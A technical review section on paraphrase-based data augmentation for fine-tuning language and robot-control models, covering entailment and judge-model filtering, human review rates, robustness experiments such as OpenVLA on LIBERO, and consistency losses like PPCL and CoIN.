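An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. If the original doesn't entail the paraphrase, the paraphrase has probably added or changed something, as when "Nitrogen makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere" becomes "Nitrogen makes up 78% of the Earth's atmosphere". If the paraphrase doesn't entail the original, it has probably left something out, as when the same sentence becomes "The Earth's atmosphere contains nitrogen". Even a perfect entailment test only compares the two texts, so a faithful paraphrase of a false statement passes.

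Nguyen used this check to build training data for a small model that rewrites Vietnamese text lightly or heavily on request. A pair had to score at least 0.80 for entailment in both directions. Simpler rules first removed duplicates and malformed text, leaving 296,081 candidates, and the entailment check then rejected about 30% of them. Many of those rejections were probably mistakes, because the entailment model was wrong about half the time on pairs that failed in both directions.

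To test whether filtering helps, Nguyen trained one model on unfiltered paraphrases and another on filtered ones. When asked for a heavy rewrite, the first model changed the text enough while keeping its meaning in 54% of cases, and the second did so in 71%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 9 to 24 percentage points. The gain held for both questions and other sentences, and no other step in the pipeline had such a consistent effect.

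However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the meaning filter. The filtered training set also left out pairs with moderate rewording, which increased the difference between light and heavy rewrites, and a larger difference raises the success score. Meaning preservation alone rose only from 86% to 89% for heavy rewrites and stayed at 90% for light ones. With one training run per model, the experiment supports filtering in general but doesn't establish how much the meaning filter contributed. It also tested a model that writes paraphrases, so it doesn't show how much filtering helps a model that answers questions.

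Nguyen also found a serious gap in the entailment test. Models trained on an existing Vietnamese dataset with almost no questions often answered questions instead of rewording them. For example, they turned a question about the limits on a monarch into a statement that a monarch has restricted power. Between 60% and 68% of such statements passed the test in both directions. In a training set, this error could put the answer into the question. Nguyen suggests adding a simple check that a reworded question is still a question.

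### Judge models and human review

A judge model is a language model that a developer asks whether two texts mean the same thing. It can apply conditions that an entailment model lacks, such as a requirement that questions stay questions. Nguyen trained the small Vietnamese model to act as a judge too, and it detected every change a program had made to a negation, number or name. It did much worse on heavily reworded pairs, where a developer most needs a judge. It was correct on 71% of those pairs when the meaning was the same and 61% when it was different.

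A judge may also miss the same errors as the generator. In Nguyen's pipeline, a single Gemma 4 model wrote some of the training examples, graded them and rated part of the final output. Nguyen acknowledges that this may have favoured the trained model on the tasks Gemma rated.

In human review, the error rate varied with the kind of rewording. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 make five kinds of change to short English descriptions of people. Annotators then checked whether 4,452 results followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the original meaning. The table gives the rates for GPT-4o first and DeepSeek second. The share with a changed meaning is calculated from the published error rates. The last column pools both models and shows how many of the paraphrases that passed an automatic filter were valid.

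| Requested change | Valid | Meaning changed | Valid after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% / 65% | 2% / 2% | 89% |
| Synonyms | 77% / 62% | 9% / 20% | 67% |
| Active to passive or the reverse | 33% / 39% | 21% / 11% | 43% |
| Formal style | 92% / 89% | 2% / 4% | 93% |
| African American English | 72% / 76% | 0% / 1% | 83% |

Most failures left the meaning intact. The models often altered words they had been told to leave alone, which spoils a study of one kind of wording but may not matter for training. Synonyms were riskier because they could change the meaning. In one case, a family that needed "a new roommate" and had two interested friends became a family that needed "a novel lodger" and had two "fascinated" mates.

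The automatic filter required an embedding similarity above 0.75, applied rules for each type of change, and limited perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It helped a great deal with preposition changes but apparently not at all with synonym changes. It wrongly accepted "the family for young kids" as a paraphrase of "the family with young kids" and rejected a valid sentence in which a dispute was "turning quite fiery". The perplexity limit also hurt results on African American English, possibly because the model used to measure perplexity was biased against the dialect. Chataigner and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit the human annotations, so the filter may do worse on new data.

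People don't always agree either. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.75 for prepositions and formal style but only about 0.2 for synonyms, mostly because the annotators disagreed about what sounded natural. A third annotator settled these cases, but a filter can't be expected to reproduce a standard that people apply inconsistently.

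Human review is also slow. Checking ten paraphrases of every input in a set of 5,000 examples would mean reading 50,000 texts. Ten paraphrases of the instruction would add only ten more, so every one of those is worth checking by hand.

Keeping only the paraphrases that the model already answers correctly would discard examples that a developer needs to train for robustness. Yu and colleagues, in their work on *Hallucination-R1*, describe a case in which the original question moved a model towards the right answer in its later layers, while an equivalent paraphrase moved it towards a wrong one. Pluščec and Šnajder describe a similar filter, which kept the examples on which an existing model was most confident. It made the model more resistant to adversarial attacks but didn't improve its ordinary performance.

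### Common or rare wording

When several paraphrases pass every check, the developer still has to choose among them. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) tested whether common wording is better. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each sentence in simple, common words and ten in rare, complex ones. The researchers scored each version by the geometric mean of its word frequencies and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions. Three annotators then compared both with the original.

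A strict human check can remove much of the material. Only 738 of 1,319 math problems passed one that required every annotator to be sure that all three versions meant the same. The 44% rejection rate is not an error rate for ordinary paraphrases, because the researchers had picked the two most extreme versions out of twenty and rejected any doubtful case.

Common wording clearly helped in prompting. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common wording and 63.6% in rare wording, and two other models also showed gaps of about eight points. These gaps are larger than the usual effects of paraphrasing in the previous section, probably because the test compared extremes.

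The results for fine-tuning are mixed. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate English into four languages. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| English training sentences | Kabuverdianu | Kikuyu | Pangasinan | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4.68 | 1.28 | 4.51 | 4.20 |
| Rare wording | 4.39 | 1.42 | 3.91 | 3.22 |
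| Common wording | 5.25 | 1.24 | 3.78 | 3.92 |
| Common wording, sorted from rarest to most common | 5.40 | 1.66 | 4.91 | 4.60 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that common wording is better for training too. But when the sentences weren't sorted, common wording beat rare wording in only two of the four languages and the original wording in only one. On a second measure, based on letters instead of words, it beat each of them in three. Sorting the sentences gave the best result in every language on both measures, so the order may have mattered more than the choice of words. The researchers also replaced the original sentences instead of adding to them, so their results don't establish which paraphrases to add to a training set.

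### Keeping the answer or rewording it

Keeping the answer fixed works well for labels, numbers and short facts, because the developer then has to check only the new input for changes in meaning. Tasks with many good outputs, such as translation, are better suited to rewording the answer too. Training on several translations can make a model more likely to produce wordings that are correct but differ from the reference style, so the sign-language study ended with a round of training on the original translations only.

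A reworded answer must still fit its reworded question. Chen and colleagues' ocean study reworded the two together. If a developer rewords them separately, the answer may no longer fit, even though each text looks like a reasonable paraphrase of its original.

The risk is greatest when the label describes a relation between two sentences. Suppose the first is "A poodle is asleep on the sofa", the second is "An animal is asleep on the sofa", and the label is "follows". The label stays correct if only "poodle" becomes "pet", or if only "animal" becomes "dog". If both change, the label is wrong, because a sleeping pet need not be a dog.

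A strict entailment test in both directions would reject both these changes. The looser standard from earlier, which requires only that the label still be correct, would accept both if applied to one sentence at a time, so a developer who uses it has to check the finished pair or reword only one side. *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019) applies back-translation to both questions and passages and discards examples whose answer can no longer be found. This detects missing answers but not questions whose meaning has changed. The biomedical study makes two new examples from each original, one with a reworded question and one with a reworded passage, so each reworded text is paired with an original one.

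## Does training on paraphrases make a model robust to new wordings?

Training on paraphrases can make a model much less sensitive to new machine-written wordings. In the best-controlled experiments, the gain comes from the paraphrases rather than from extra training. There is less evidence about wordings that people write. One robot-control model whose training data included rewordings still failed most attempts at a task when one word was removed from the instruction.

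### Why varied wording should help

A model trained on "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" only in that form can tie "nitrogen" to the words "makes up". If the training data also contain the three paraphrases from the first section, all four versions share the meaning, but only one contains those words. A weight change that ties "nitrogen" to the meaning reduces the error on all four, while one that ties it to "makes up" helps with only one. Training therefore strengthens features that survive rewording more than features specific to one wording.

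Paraphrasing also leaves some shallow features unchanged. The word "gas" is in all four versions, so a model could tie "nitrogen" to "gas" and answer every version correctly. Paraphrases weaken only the cues they vary, so weakening this one requires training questions about other gases.

A model with enough capacity can memorise the answer to each wording separately. It would then do well on the paraphrases it was trained on but no better than before on held-out ones. If it instead learns what the paraphrases have in common, its accuracy should rise on held-out paraphrases too, at least those that vary the wording in similar ways. The benefit should be largest for a model that previously saw only one wording per task.

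### A controlled test on robots

Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They suit this test because the robot either completes the task or doesn't, which avoids most of the scoring problems described earlier. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, on simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The released model had learned ten tasks with one instruction each, and the standard test repeats those instructions exactly.

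Li and colleagues gave the model 2,000 more steps of LoRA training on the same demonstrations, but replaced each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases. The movements it had to imitate stayed the same. A matched control received the same extra training with the original instructions. The table gives success rates over 250 attempts from the same starting positions:

| Model | Original instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | Held-out paraphrases |
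|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the released model's score by 38.0 points and the control's by 32.0. The paraphrase-trained model scored 2.0 points higher with a paraphrase than with the original instruction. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −4 to +8 points, so the drop disappeared, but there is no good evidence that the model does better with paraphrases. In a repeat with another random seed, paraphrasing lowered the paraphrase-trained model's score by 2.0 points and its control's by 36.8.

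The paraphrase-trained model beat the control by 27.2 points on held-out paraphrases, which were in a different style, with polite phrases and filler words at the start. Memorisation can't explain this result, though it could explain the one on wordings from the training pool. The held-out paraphrases were a somewhat easier test, since the released model also did better on them than on the other paraphrases.

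Before paraphrase training, the drop in score depended heavily on the type of rewording. The released model lost 14.8 points when words were substituted, 48.0 when the sentence structure changed, and 28.8 with typos and irregular capitals. After training, it gained 0.8 points with word substitutions, and lost 2.4 with structural changes and 6.8 with typos and irregular capitals. The training paraphrases had no deliberate typos, so some of the benefit seems to carry over to a new kind of variation, although some of the typo items also reworded the instruction.

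A robot could also become robust to wording by ignoring the instruction and relying on the picture. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving the model the instruction for a different task. The paraphrase-trained model completed the task set up in the scene in only 2.8% of attempts, so it was still using the instruction. They repeated the experiment on another set of ten tasks that share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. Before paraphrase training, rewording the instructions lowered the success rate by 36.8 points. After it, the drop was 4.0 points, compared with 43.6 for the control.

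OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger model from the same family, had less to gain from paraphrase training. Paraphrases lowered its score by 10.4 points on the shared-scene tasks and had no measurable effect on the other sets. Training on paraphrases eliminated that drop and reduced the drop on held-out wordings from 8.0 points to 2.0. In the control, the two drops were still 10.0 and 7.2 points.

Combining several paraphrases when running the model was a poor substitute for training on them. Li and colleagues gave the released OpenVLA model three paraphrases at every step and carried out whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two. This method succeeded in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase. Combining actions cancels errors that differ between wordings but not errors they share.

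These experiments have two weaknesses. Language models from one vendor wrote and checked all the paraphrases, including the held-out ones. One author also judged that 78 of the 240 test paraphrases changed the task, although the judge model had accepted them. The measured drops in performance from rewording hardly changed when Li and colleagues left out those 78.

### Does the gain carry over to another generator?

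The eye-disease study *RetiJev* tests this on a 0.8-billion-weight model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the standard notes and the training paraphrases, and Qwen3.8-Flash wrote paraphrases used only for testing. Adding paraphrases to the training data raised accuracy from 83.0% to 99.5% on new DeepSeek paraphrases and from 78.1% to 97.4% on Qwen's. Part of the improvement may reflect DeepSeek's style of paraphrasing, but most of it carried over to Qwen's paraphrases.

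Meaning drift is an unlikely explanation here because the notes passed a check that most datasets can't use. A program chose each patient's findings, and a language model turned them into a note. A separate call to a language model then tried to recover the findings from the note, and the developers kept the note only if every required finding matched.

The paraphrase-trained model also had more notes to learn from, and the comparison has no control model trained on extra copies of the standard notes. Extra copies would probably not have closed the gap, since the model trained only on standard notes already made almost no errors on new standard notes. On paraphrases, however, it did worse than a general 27-billion-parameter model with no training on the task, which scored 84.7% and 83.3%. Fine-tuning on a single style had therefore made the small model accurate on that style but unreliable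 when the wording changed.

Yu and colleagues trained a model on deliberately difficult paraphrases. They first used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter paraphrase generator, rewarding it for paraphrases that a judge model accepted as equivalent, that differed from the other candidates, and that made a question-answering model answer incorrectly. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on accepted paraphrases from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, pairing each paraphrase with the original answer.

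They tested the result on separate questions, with up to eight paraphrases each from four generators:

| Generator of the test paraphrases | Worst-case accuracy, before and after | Any-accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1, also used for training | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

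Worst-case accuracy rose about as much on paraphrases from unfamiliar generators as on those from the training generator, so the model had not just adapted to one generator's style. It also rose on PopQA, a different set of factual questions, from 3.8% to 8.1% with the training generator's paraphrases. Any-accuracy fell in every case. Fine-tuning apparently made the model's answers more consistent, and some questions it had previously answered correctly in a few wordings it now answered incorrectly in all of them.

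The paraphrases may not have caused the improvement, because Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, not with one trained on the original questions. The earlier search experiments showed that fine-tuning on a single wording can also make a model much steadier. On PopQA, some of the improvement may also come from the model learning a short answer format, since answers are scored by exact matching. The published comparison covers only paraphrases, so it doesn't show how accuracy on the original questions changed.

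### Multiple-choice questions selected for inconsistency

The *RoParQ* experiments by Choi have a similar gap and a selection problem. Choi took questions from three sets on general knowledge and common sense (MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA) and one on mathematics (MathQA). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both paraphrases, each with the options in eight orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered exactly one or two of the three wordings correctly in all eight orders.

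Fine-tuning used 70% of these questions. Each training example contained an original question and a paraphrase, and the model had to restate the question, paraphrase it and confirm that the same option was still correct. The training therefore taught a checking procedure as well as new wordings. In this table of test results, XParaCon is converted back to the average standard deviation across wordings, so lower is better:

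| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: deviation | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.220 → 0.162 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.158 → 0.138 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.139 → 0.132 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Five of the six deviations fell, and Llama's fell the most in absolute terms. But Choi had selected the questions because Llama was inconsistent on them before training. Such a set includes many borderline cases, and almost any further training would probably make Llama look more consistent on them. Mistral and Qwen are the fairer test because Choi didn't use them to select the questions. Both improved only slightly on general knowledge, and Mistral became less consistent on mathematics.

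The same two generators wrote the training and test paraphrases, and there was no control model trained only on the original questions. The accuracies combine all three wordings, so they don't isolate the effect on the original wording. Still, Llama's accuracy on mathematics fell 5.3 points while its consistency score improved, so greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy.

### Training with many instructions

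Instruction paraphrases have also produced large gains. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write instructions for reasoning and reading tasks, then randomly split the instructions into 400 for training and 50 for testing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA, switching to another random instruction every few steps, and compared it with models trained with a single instruction.

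The average accuracy over five tests was 81.9% after training with one human-written instruction, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the 50 test instructions. An automatic search for the best single instruction gave 83.3% and 3.6 points. Training with many instructions gave 87.5% and 1.3 points. (These last figures use one setting throughout. The main published results take the best setting for each task, which raises the average accuracy by only 0.1 points.)

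The comparison supports training on varied instructions fairly well, because the single-instruction models had the same task data and also used LoRA. But all the test instructions came from the same ten generators as the training instructions. Wei and colleagues scored every model only on the 50 test instructions, so they could have missed a small loss on the human-written instruction.

Part of the gain may come from the form of the answers. The tests took an average of 1.0 hour to run on the model trained on many instructions and 4.8 hours on the one trained on a human-written instruction, a difference Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter outputs. The first model may have learned to answer briefly under any instruction, which is useful in practice but is not the same as understanding more instructions.

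### The price on the original wording

Adding paraphrases gives the original wording a smaller share of the training. In the usual set of N(1 + K) examples with K = 8, the original is only one copy in nine. Najafi and Fyshe (2024), in *RIFF*, avoided this by giving all the paraphrases of a text the same combined weight as the original. For an input x with label y and paraphrases z₁ to z_K, they maximised

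log P(y | x) + (1/K) Σ log P(y | z_k).

They tested this on RoBERTa-large with only 16 examples per class and eight paraphrases of each. The augmented models were more accurate on paraphrased test inputs, although the same generator had written the training and test paraphrases. On the original wording, the effect depended on how they fine-tuned the model. The table sets their averages over six classification tasks beside results from the other studies that report this comparison:

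| Model and fine-tuning method | Trained on originals only | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LoRA (Li and colleagues) | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.8-billion-weight grading model (*RetiJev*) | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, LoRA (Najafi and Fyshe) | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, all weights | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, soft prompts | 76.1% | 78.3% |

Soft prompts are small sets of trainable numbers placed before the input, with the rest of the model frozen. Apart from the gain with soft prompts, the differences are small. OpenVLA's accuracy on the original instruction fell by 4.0 points after the extra training, but the control's fell by 2.8, so most of the loss seems to come from the extra training itself. Averages can hide larger losses on single tasks. In Najafi and Fyshe's experiments with LoRA, accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 89.3% to 84.8%.

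*Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) reports a clearer loss. The study trained language models to compose music under several constraints and scored how often a piece satisfied all of them. A model trained on one wording scored 0.122 lower when the test used a new English wording. A model trained on three wordings scored only 0.018 lower, but with the original wording it was 0.05 to 0.11 below the single-wording model on four groups of problems, including the two used in the reworded test.

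Given both figures, the model trained on three wordings outperformed the other on the new wording by at most about 0.05, and possibly not at all. A smaller drop after rewording is therefore not enough to show that training helped. OpenVLA provides stronger evidence, because its paraphrase-trained version scored 83.6% on held-out wordings, compared with 56.4% for the control.

### Why one word can still matter

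Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied a robot model called π0 that other researchers had fine-tuned with rewordings. They estimate that this augmentation had raised success on naturally worded requests by a relative 20%. Yet the model succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% of the time when "purple" was removed. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 percentage points, and writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised it by 44.

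Part of the apparent conflict between these results and the disappearance of OpenVLA's 38-point drop comes from what the researchers measured. Li and colleagues averaged over three paraphrases for each of ten tasks. If one of those thirty wordings had lowered success by 61 points, the average would have fallen by only about two points. Watts and Cui instead searched for the worst cases. They used a language model to suggest, from earlier results, pairs of wordings that might differ in success, and kept the pairs with a statistically significant gap.

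The study did not correct for the number of pairs tested, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The largest gap, 61 points, can't plausibly be due to chance, because it is more than nine standard errors with 72 attempts per wording. The search also doesn't fully explain the gaps. On 12 tasks reserved for the final test, the model succeeded 36.1% of the time with the standard instructions, 26.0% with natural machine-written requests and 23.0% with human-written ones. The first figure is imprecise because each task had only one standard instruction, but the comparison suggests that ordinary rewording still reduced success substantially.

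The two studies also changed different words. Li and colleagues told their generator to preserve every object, and they report that it did. Many of Watts and Cui's largest gaps come from changing an object's name or adding its colour. In another test of OpenVLA-OFT, which Li and colleagues cite, rewordings that included such changes lowered the score by about 33 points on tasks where Li and colleagues' own paraphrases lowered it by 10.4. Their training experiment therefore leaves out a kind of rewording that may be especially harmful. If every paraphrase says "plate", the model has no chance to learn that "dish" can mean the same object.

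Unfamiliar tasks may also contribute. OpenVLA's tests used the ten tasks from its fine-tuning, while 12 of the 20 tasks available for π0 named something absent from its training instructions. On the reserved tasks, success with the standard instructions was 21 points lower for those with unfamiliar nouns. Using the best wording Watts and Cui could find for each task reduced the gap to 3 points. But unfamiliarity can't explain every large swing. In another model, π0.5, they found significant swings in 44% of the pairs they tested on tasks from its fine-tuning and only 5% of those on other tasks.

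The human-written requests came from 37 people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task without seeing its standard instruction. Li and colleagues had no human-written requests, so their result doesn't show how well paraphrase training would prepare OpenVLA for them. Watts and Cui used a language model to rewrite each request for π0 according to a set of rules. The rules, such as using "plate" instead of "dish", were learned from the robot's earlier successes and failures. This raised π0's success rate on the human-written requests from 23% to about 28% without changing the model's weights.

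## Does explicitly rewarding matching answers add anything to augmentation?

Rewarding a model for matching answers usually adds little once the model trains on several wordings. The clearest gain was in a 2024 study of voice commands. In two 2026 studies, ordinary training on varied wordings did about as well as training that also rewarded matching answers.

### The consistency loss

Plain augmentation treats every paraphrase as a separate example. The model learns to answer "nitrogen" to the original question and "nitrogen" to the paraphrase, but nothing in training compares the two outputs. The alternative is to run both wordings through the model in the same step and add a penalty for disagreement, called a *consistency loss*:

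L = L_task + λ · D(p, q)

L_task is the usual loss on the correct answer, summed over both wordings. p and q are the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs after the first and second wording. D measures how far apart p and q are, and λ sets the weight of D.

A common choice for D is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

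JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

With natural logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. Some studies use symmetric KL instead, which adds KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) and has no upper limit.

Suppose a model labels a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and "Relevant" is correct. Here are four possible states of the model, with λ = 1:

| State | P(Relevant), original | P(Relevant), paraphrase | Task loss | JS | Total |
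|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Right on one | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| Undecided on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Wrong on both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

In the second row, m is (0.6, 0.4), the two KL values are 0.226 and 0.184, and JS is their average. JS is zero in the other three rows, so by itself it treats two identical wrong answers the same as two right ones. The task loss normally prevents this, but if λ is above about 16, being wrong on both wordings has a lower total than being right on one. Being undecided on both has a lower total than being right on one when λ is above only about 0.4. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less sure of an answer it had right.

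*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) first used symmetric KL alone to train a model that answers questions about medical images. The model learned to give the same answer to every question. The paper then added an accuracy loss, weighted equally with the KL term.

### A gain on voice commands

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that an early version of the loss term rewarding matching answers brought consistent but modest gains on reworded instructions. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the term from that of the paraphrases. Its method, PPCL, adds the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the model's outputs on the original and reworded text to the task losses on both.

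They trained LLaMA 7B to interpret commands such as "wake me up at five am this week". The model has to name the intent, setting an alarm, and label the details, such as the time and date. Paraphrasing the test commands lowered its intent accuracy by 8.6% and its score on details by 16.1%, relative to the original commands. The table gives the share of each loss that different kinds of training recovered:

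| Training | Intent | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, with JS but no task loss on paraphrases | 9% | 6% |
| About 6,000 paraphrases, no JS | 31% | 45% |
| About 6,000 paraphrases, with JS | 57% | 60% |
| About 50,000 paraphrases, no JS | 57% | 74% |

With the same 6,000 paraphrases, JS raised recovery from 31% to 57% for intents and from 45% to 60% for details. A larger set of paraphrases did as well or better without JS, so JS is most useful here when good paraphrases are scarce. Its benefit also depended on the type of change. For intents, it raised recovery from 60% to 73% with synonyms, but only from 46% to 47% with words that sound alike.

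These figures have no confidence intervals, and Qiang and colleagues tuned the weights of the three loss terms for each dataset, which may favour the full method. When comparing paraphrases, they also average the probabilities over all output positions before calculating JS, because the outputs can differ in length. That average ignores order, so two outputs with the same labels in different places can look alike.

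### Matching internal states

Contrastive instruction tuning, or CoIN, compares a model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, take the state at the last token, after the model has processed the instruction, the input and the answer. They add this loss:

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the states for one example under two wordings of the instruction. Each sⱼ⁻ is the similarity to an example with the same instruction but a different input and answer. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity. The loss falls as the states for the two wordings move closer together and those for the other examples move away.

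CoIN raised the accuracy of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, by an average of 2.5 points on unseen instructions for ten language tasks. The comparison model was trained on the same data with only the usual loss, so the gain comes from CoIN's added loss term. But matched examples always share an answer and contrasting examples never do, so a model can reduce the added loss by grouping its internal states by answer, without learning much about the instruction.

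### The 2026 comparisons

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested both methods on four models. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 datasets from types of task that were absent from training. The different versions of an instruction varied in wording, framing and the order of answer options. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the reference answer. Each cell gives the average over all versions and then the score on the worst one:

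| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Several versions, shuffled | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

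PPCL and CoIN need versions that share the same expected answer, so the fairest baseline is the second row, which also uses only those versions. Both methods did worse than this baseline on the smallest model. On the other models, they changed the scores by at most 0.02, except that CoIN raised Llama 3.1 8B's worst score from 0.473 to 0.530. But that model had already scored 0.519 after training on one version per dataset.

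PPCL did better on Llama 3.1 8B when Sadrieh and Štefánik took the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. PPCL then had the highest average accuracy, 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for shuffled training on all versions.

Changing how examples were grouped into batches sometimes helped more than adding a loss term that rewards matching answers. Llama 3.2 1B's worst score was 0.363 when each training batch used only one version of the instructions, and 0.310 when all versions were shuffled together. Batching by version requires no extra loss term or matched pairs.

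Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's settings, but they tested four weights for PPCL's JS term on the smallest Qwen model. The average score was 0.509 at weights of 0.1 and 1, 0.495 at 10, and 0.353 at 100. The drop at 100 fits the worked example, in which a heavy weight rewards agreement more than a right answer.

Averages over a whole test set could hide whether individual answers became more stable, so the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measured how much each example's score varied across versions of the instruction. Neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably reduced that variation.

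Changing the training updates themselves nearly halved it in models with all their weights trained. Each version of an instruction pushes every weight up or down, and for 57% of the weights at least two versions pushed in opposite directions, compared with about 94% expected from five unrelated updates. Sadrieh kept only the pushes in the majority direction for each weight, which reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

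### Why the added terms did so little

Ordinary training on several wordings already makes the outputs more alike. On new examples of the training tasks, Llama 3.2 1B's average JS between versions was 0.109 after training on one version per dataset. Shuffled training on all versions reduced it to 0.032 and PPCL reduced it to 0.024, so most of the reduction came without an explicit reward for matching answers.

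On new types of task, PPCL's small advantage disappeared for the same model, which had a JS of 0.084 after shuffled training and 0.088 after PPCL. But PPCL kept a slight advantage for Llama 3.1 8B, with a JS of 0.062 compared with 0.068 after shuffled training.

Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar a model's states were for two versions of one example than for two different examples. After the answer, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, CoIN's advantage fell to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models CoIN did worse than the best ordinary training. CoIN therefore mostly organised the states that come after the answer.

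Developers usually fine-tune for one task and want it to work in other wordings, so new types of task are a harder test than most of them need. Li and colleagues tested different wordings of the same task in their October 2026 robot study. They gave OpenVLA the original instruction and a paraphrase with the same camera image, and added the symmetric KL divergence between the two predicted actions to the training loss. The divergence for each part of the action fell from 6.62 to 0.06 during training.

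With the term, the robot succeeded in 81.6% of attempts on paraphrases from the training pool and 81.2% on held-out ones. With ordinary augmentation, it succeeded in 83.6% on both. Neither difference is statistically reliable, and the intervals range from a gain of about three points to a loss of seven or eight. The term might have a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect, but it wasn't necessary for removing OpenVLA's original 38-point drop.

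### Rewarding correct answers and training on disturbances

Some methods aim for consistency but reward correct answers rather than matching ones. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model in two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning with paraphrased instructions. In the second, the model answers the same input under several instructions and grades each answer against the reference. Training then makes the top-graded answers more probable than the rest. Two identical wrong answers get no reward for matching, as they would with JS alone.

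The table gives the share of answer pairs that GPT-4 judged consistent on unfamiliar tasks:

| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrased instructions | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

The first two columns used equally large training sets, so paraphrasing itself probably helped. The second stage added another 1 to 5 points and also increased overlap with the reference answers. But some of its gain may come from extra training, because it made three more passes through the training data and no control used those passes for ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage also depends on good grades. When the original Vicuna 13B did the grading instead of the fine-tuned version, the final model scored lower than it had after the first stage.

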